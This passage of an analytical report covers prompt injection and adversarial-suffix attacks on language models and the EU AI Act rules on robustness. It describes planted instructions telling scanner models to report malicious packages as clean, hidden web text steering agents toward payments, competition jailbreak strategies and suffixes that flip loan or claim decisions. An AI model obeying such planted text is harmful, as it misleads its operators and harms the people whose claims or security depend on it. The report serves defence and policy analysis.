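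GuardBreaker reverses the usual jailbreak because the attacker wants the model to refuse. The attack needs no search, because the attacker adds a comment containing a request that developers generally train their models to refuse. The same comment could therefore work in any file and against many different scanners. Stronger refusal training could make the attack more effective. The scanner's operator can limit the damage by having a person review any file the model refuses to read, instead of passing it as clean.

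Malicious packages in public software libraries have carried similar tricks. WeLiveSecurity cites packages with fake system instructions and a prompt telling any model that read the file to report it as clean. Another package repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the scanner model's context window. Attackers have also put plain instructions on web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

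### A competition with 464 attackers

Competitions give better evidence of what skilled attackers choose, because the organisers can see every attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios.

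Each participant wrote text for one fixed place in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. In one scenario, the text had to make the agent mark a message about an important contract deadline as read. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked whether the agent's final answer gave the user any sign of it.

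Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate was 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% on Kimi K2, 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. At least one attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates are hard to apply to real deployments. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked providers to switch off their extra filters. A real attacker would usually have less information and face more filters. But the attempts also include trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.

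The competition's web page did not let participants compute gradients on the models. It also hid the models' names, so participants could not tell which ones had public weights. They could still have pasted in strings optimised elsewhere. The three most successful strategies all used readable text: fake reasoning steps (4.3% of attempts succeeded), instructions to stop thinking critically (4.1%), and promises or threats (4.0%). None did much better than the overall success rate of 3.2%.

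Some of the hand-written attacks were loosely universal, in that they worked across scenarios and models with only small changes in wording. The largest group was 63 attacks by one participant that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. They covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and worked on nine models. One person with a good template can therefore get much of the reach that a universal suffix is supposed to provide.

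To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model:

| Where the attacks first succeeded | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

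Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on robust ones. A likely reason is that simple tricks were enough to beat the weak models, so participants had no need to look further. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated some of the transfer rates.

Attackers who depend on gradients have to start from an open model, so poor transfer to closed models limits them. The attacks on Qwen, an open model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. People wrote these attacks by hand, so the result may not hold for gradient-based suffixes, but laboratory tests have also found low transfer from small open models to recent closed ones.

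### The jailbreaks that carried over

*Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop interview with Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, seems to point the other way. Its summary mentions jailbreaks "found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems", but doesn't name a study or a method.

The description fits the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, which Fredrikson co-wrote and which used gradients. If the interview refers to that work, the frontier systems were those of 2023 and the attackers were researchers. Fredrikson also co-wrote *Transferable adversarial attacks on black-box vision-language models* (2025), so he may have had both papers in mind. Either way, the summary is not evidence that criminals use such suffixes today.

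Gray Swan has built an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, called Shade, which Anthropic has used to test its models. In Latent Space's June 2026 podcast *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter said that Shade had become better than people at breaking models. Fredrikson limited the claim to a fixed amount of time and a specific set of tasks. Reinforcement learning also uses gradients, but they come from the attacking model, so the method works on a target whose weights are secret.

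Companies also search for adversarial token strings when they test their own products. Willison describes a Google test that appends random tokens to a prompt injection and checks whether they raise a score for the attack's success. Optimised attacks are therefore used in practice, but the known users are authorised testers.

### Why attackers choose other methods

The price of computing does not explain this. A 48-minute search with an improved GCG costs $2.40, assuming a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI spent more testing commercial models, but less than $300 in usage fees for each jailbreak it found.

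The two sums buy different things. FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked on the commercial model itself, and the "universal" ones got detailed answers to at least 75% of the questions in an area such as ransomware. The $2.40 buys a suffix for one request on an open model, and that suffix may not work on the model the attacker wants to target. An attacker whose plain-language attack fails can also read the refusal and try another wording, whereas a failed suffix gives little hint of what to change. Plain-language attacks also get past filters that look for gibberish.

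Plain-language attacks also still work well enough. FAR.AI mainly used social engineering and pressure, and The Cognitive Revolution reports that exotic methods such as scrambling characters helped only slightly. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every leading model could be jailbroken. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for some other harmful content. The same institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

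Sometimes a small change of wording is enough to get past a refusal. When the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, press coverage discussed a test in which one of them, Fable, refused to review insecure code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code". Willison reproduces the passage, in which a security researcher says the model was working as intended. Whether or not this counts as a jailbreak, finding it did not require a search program.

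An attacker can also deceive a person instead of attacking the model. Fredrikson described a contest in which people and AI agents did the same tasks in a web browser while attackers tried to mislead them. Skilled attackers misled the people 60–70% of the time, but misled a couple of the AI models much less often.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a similar preference for familiar methods in attacks that use AI against ordinary computer systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's November account of a sharp increase in such attacks since September. AI agents made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Because these attacks did not target language models, they are only indirect evidence about suffixes, but they suggest that attackers apply new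 technology to old methods while those methods still work.

The NCSC attributes the low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models" and partly to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. Attackers who run a model themselves have little use for an adversarial suffix.

### Deployments that would change the choice

Adversarial suffixes become more attractive when the target runs an unmodified open model, because the attacker can optimize one on a private copy. But open weights also help attackers who write prompts by hand. Davies reports that open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker has no reason to search for a suffix if a handwritten prompt already works.

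An attacker has a reason to use optimised suffixes when plain sentences fail. Plain commands failed against the commercial decision model Jev, but optimised suffixes often worked. If an insurer used an open model in the same way, to choose between fixed answers, an attacker could use gradients to search for a suffix. Such an attack would also be among the hardest to detect, so the lack of reported cases should not reassure the insurer much.

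Searching for an adversarial suffix is more profitable when many organisations use the same model. Kolter warns of correlated failures because "everyone is using a few models". Suppose a search costs an attacker $1,000 in labour and computing, each success is worth $50, and the suffix works 20% of the time. Each attempt then brings in $10 on average, so the attacker needs 100 attempts to break even. Targeting one employer with ten vacancies would not be worthwhile, but targeting a screening model that one company supplies to 500 employers would be. Retraining the model separately for each client might make a suffix less reusable, though the supplier would have to test that.

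Attacks may also come to require less labour. The AI agents in *Claudini* wrote better search algorithms than the published ones, and an attacker could use such an algorithm without understanding it. Google expects prompt injection to become more common and more sophisticated as automation makes attacks cheaper.

Operators can improve their chances of noticing an attack. Small alterations disabled most of the suffixes found for Jev, so a lender could reword the free text in a sample of applications without changing its meaning, then run the model again. Some decisions will change even when there was no attack, but a person could read the applications whose decisions changed and look for text that doesn't belong.

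## What law and standards ask of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against adversarial inputs, but not before December 2027. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Providers have most of the duties under the Act. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. An insurer that builds and uses its own claims model is both a provider and a deployer.

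### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes into the high-risk category. The first is for products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as the one on medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second route is for the uses listed in Annex III, which include ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit, deciding on public benefits and prioritising emergency calls.

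The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, not how easily someone can attack it. A lender's credit-scoring model is listed in Annex III. A general chatbot or coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category, although some of the clearest attack demonstrations targeted LeChat and coding agents.

Industrial robots fall under separate rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's robustness rules don't apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

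Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a model that assesses risk or sets premiums for health or life insurance is high-risk. This doesn't extend to models that check whether a health-insurance claim is valid or how much to pay, even though their output may affect what the customer gets. The Annex III entry on insurance also doesn't cover motor or home insurance. Public sickness benefits come under a separate high-risk entry, so a benefits office and a private insurer could run the same model on similar claims and only the benefits office would have a high-risk system.

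The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems will not be binding even when final, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the AI Act to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

### Article 15

The robustness rules are in the European Commission's *Article 15*. One paragraph covers errors and faults that arise in ordinary use, and another covers deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction between adversarial robustness and ordinary robustness, which often concerns data that differ from the training data.

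Under the paragraph on attacks, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

A suffix that flips a decision about an unchanged document fits that definition. A jailbreak fits less clearly, because a model that answers a forbidden request may answer it correctly. Whether a job applicant counts as an unauthorised third party is also debatable. The employer invited the applicant to send a CV, but the fact that it did not invite them to manipulate the score probably matters more.

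Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no maximum attack success rate. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. Neither article specifies how thorough the testing must be. Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 4% to 84%, so a provider could honestly report a low figure after a weak search.

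### Dates and exemptions

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |
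| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells its first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to private employers without meeting Article 15. Only tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2030.

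This exemption helps an attacker who has a universal suffix, because the suffix stays useful as long as the model doesn't change. It also gives a provider a reason not to redesign a vulnerable system, because a significant redesign would make all the duties apply at once. The exemption's effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining against attacks as a significant change.

The amendment could also reduce what Article 15 requires of medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there.

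### The draft cybersecurity standard

Providers will look to harmonised standards for the detail that Article 15 lacks. A provider that follows one gets a legal presumption that its system meets the corresponding requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By that date only one standard had come out, on quality management.

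The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In Germany the comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well, with drafters addressing the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a gap that reviewers spotted this summer could remain in the first published text.

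The draft has clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to adversarial attacks. Its testing clauses cover the choice of attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. How much the attacker is assumed to know can determine the test result, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed.

The draft's definitions also affect what providers will test. The draft defines prompt injection, direct or indirect, as an attack that uses instructions. The suffixes found for Jev contain no instructions, so they would count as model evasion, which the draft defines as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs. A provider that tested only for prompt injection would miss them.

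CEN-CENELEC accepts in its draft that providers cannot eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A single pass mark for all systems therefore seems unlikely.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

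Most of the models in the suffix experiments are far too small to qualify. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per training token. Llama-2-7B has 7 billion weights and its developer trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the limit. A bank that builds on a model of this size cannot expect the model's developer to have run Article 55 tests.

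Even for the largest models, these tests look for dangers such as help with weapons. A model could pass them and still change a loan decision because of seven unusual words in its input. There is also no harmonised standard for how to test. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. It pointed providers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

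### Guidance from NIST and sector regulators

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, covers suffix attacks most fully. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge of the system, and it includes gradient-based searches. The taxonomy is voluntary. A tester can use it to describe an attack precisely, but it doesn't set how much resistance a system should have.

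In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which lists model evasion as a threat. The FDA expects manufacturers to explain how they manage such threats, but leaves the acceptable error rate to be decided device by device.

SR 11-7, the best-known US guidance on banks' models, dates from 2011, before anyone had attacked a neural network with altered images. In it, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have independent staff challenge a model, test it over a range of inputs and monitor its results. A bank could include adversarial suffix tests in that process, but the guidance doesn't mention inputs chosen to deceive a model.

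EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, is more specific in its Opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI. According to Investment Officer's summary, the Opinion calls for fallback plans and protection against adversarial attacks and poisoned data. A private insurer should therefore expect its supervisor to ask about adversarial suffixes even if its claims model is outside the high-risk list.

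| Document | Status | Names adversarial inputs? | Limit on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 | Yes | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | Requires adversarial testing | None |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Yes | Has a clause on acceptance criteria |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Yes | None |
| FDA draft guidance | Not binding | Yes | None |
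| SR 11-7 | Supervisory guidance | No | None |
| EIOPA Opinion | Addressed to supervisors | Yes | None |

A numerical limit on attack success would be hard to write well. "Under 1%" means little unless the rule also specifies the attack, its computing budget, what the attacker knows and who judges success. Even if every attempt in a test fails, the tester needs about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and that result applies only to the attack tested.

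### An insurer's claims

With no official number to compare against, an operator has to estimate its own risk. Suppose an insurer's model reads 10,000 claims a month and decides whether to pay each one. The expected number of wrong decisions that suffixes cause is

claims × share with a suffix × share that pass the filter × success rate

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 a month | Assumption |
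| Share with a universal suffix | 1% | Assumption; one study found hidden text in about 1% of CVs |
| Success rate | 43% | Liu and colleagues' average on Jev, not measured on claims |
| Suffixes the filter catches | 90% | Assumption |
| Honest claims the filter flags | 2% | Assumption, near Kumar and colleagues' results |

If 100 claims carry a suffix and there is no filter, the model gets 43 wrong, assuming it would otherwise have decided all 100 correctly. With the filter, 10 suffixes reach the model and about 4 succeed.

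Suppose the attacker then learns about the filter and searches for suffixes that pass it. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted GCG to a perplexity filter, it kept 24/28 of its original success rate. Their tests used jailbreaks, so the ratio is only a stand-in, but applying it here gives 43 × 24/28, or about 37 wrong decisions. The filter would then prevent one in seven errors, down from nine in ten before the attacker adapted.

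The filter also creates work for staff, who have to read the 198 honest claims it flags along with the 90 that carry a suffix. At five minutes each, the 288 claims take 24 hours. Once attackers adapt, staff will still have to read the 198 honest claims, but the filter will catch few suffixes.

The 1% is the least certain input, because nobody has published a count of optimised suffixes in real claims. If the true share is one in 10,000, the unfiltered model makes such an error about once every two months. The 43% is also uncertain, and the lowest and highest rates on Jev would mean 10 and 67 errors. If all 100 claimants copied the same suffix from the same website, their attacks would tend to succeed or fail together, so one model update might stop nearly all of them.

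### How the setting changes the estimate

Keeping the weights secret helps only if it also prevents attackers from practising their attacks. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, starting from 43 errors without a filter.

| Setting | Assumption | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified open model | Private practice raises success to 67%, Jev's worst task | 67 |
| Closed model that attackers can query | 43%, as on Jev | 43 |
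| Closed model, suffixes from other tasks | 18%, the average when suffixes moved between tasks on Jev | 18 |
| Closed model, suffixes from an unrelated open model | 2%, as in tests on recent commercial agents | 2 |
| Reviewer decides before seeing the model's answer | Catches 80% of errors | 9 |
| Reviewer sees the model's answer first | Catches 30% of errors | 30 |

The two reviewer rates are guesses. They stand for the difference between a second opinion and a signature.

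An insurer can also limit who writes to the model. Suppose it replaces free text with fixed fields in four out of five claims. If attackers don't change which claims they file, only 20 suffixes reach the model and about 9 succeed. But attackers can choose to file the kind of claim that still takes free text, which brings the number of successful attacks back to 43. A garage's invoice or a clinic's letter may also go into the same prompt as the claimant's text, so one dishonest supplier could add a suffix to hundreds of claims.

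The financial case for human review depends on how much each error costs and whether the insurer can undo it. Having a person assess all 10,000 claims takes about 833 hours, or €25,000 at €30 an hour. If the reviewer catches 80% of the 43 errors, review saves about €69,000 at €2,000 per error, but only about €6,900 at €200 per error, which is too little to justify review for this purpose alone. Review breaks even at roughly €730 per error. An insurer loses less if it later discovers wrong payments and can recover them.

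This calculation works because the harm is financial and falls mostly on the insurer. If the model approved drug orders, four undetected errors a month could be intolerable, and no later audit could reverse them. In a triage system, a patient who used a suffix to move up the queue would delay someone else's treatment.

### Whether to deploy at all

Together, a filter and a human reviewer could prevent almost all of the insurer's errors or leave more than half of them. If the filter catches 90% of suffixes and an independent reviewer catches 80% of what remains, 43 errors fall to 0.9. About 26 remain if the attacker has adapted to the filter and the reviewer mostly agrees with the model. The argument over deployment is largely about which of these calculations describes a real organisation.

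People who favour waiting can cite the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, because an operator's good test result may not survive an adaptive attack either. Layers of defence can also fail together. A suffix rewritten as fluent text may get past both a perplexity filter and a tired reviewer, in which case multiplying the two failure rates makes the system seem safer than it is. Decisions flipped by an attack are hard to notice, so operators that share a model may all miss the same attack.

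Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge that its remaining risk is acceptable, and for most uses in Annex III the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The patients or applicants whom the system affects have no say in whether that risk is acceptable.

One argument for deploying a model with layered controls is that the human clerks it would replace also make mistakes and fall for forged documents. People did worse than some AI models in the browser contest that Fredrikson described. Delay could also harm patients, if a model would have found tumours that a short-staffed clinic missed. Nobody knows how long a general solution would take, and image researchers have worked on the problem since 2013 without finding one.

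The best controls work even when an adversarial suffix succeeds against the model. Examples include a payment limit, a read-only database permission, and a restriction that keeps a robot out of occupied areas. European rules mostly support this approach. Article 15 allows backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, and the draft standard aims for proportionate protection. But permission to deploy a system with some remaining risk is not evidence that any particular risk is small. David C treats prompt injection as a risk that operators can reduce but not remove, and suggests that language models may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

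The case for layered defences is therefore strong where a limit outside the model caps the damage, and weak where safety depends on the model or a filter recognising the attack. An operator can check which applies by assuming that every attack succeeds and the filter catches none. If an insurer lets its model pay claims of up to €200 and sends larger ones to an assessor, 100 successful suffixes a month cost it at most €20,000. If a system releases drugs without a pharmacist's check, 100 attacks lead to 100 wrong orders under the same assumptions, and tests so far give no reason to assume that a filter would stop them.
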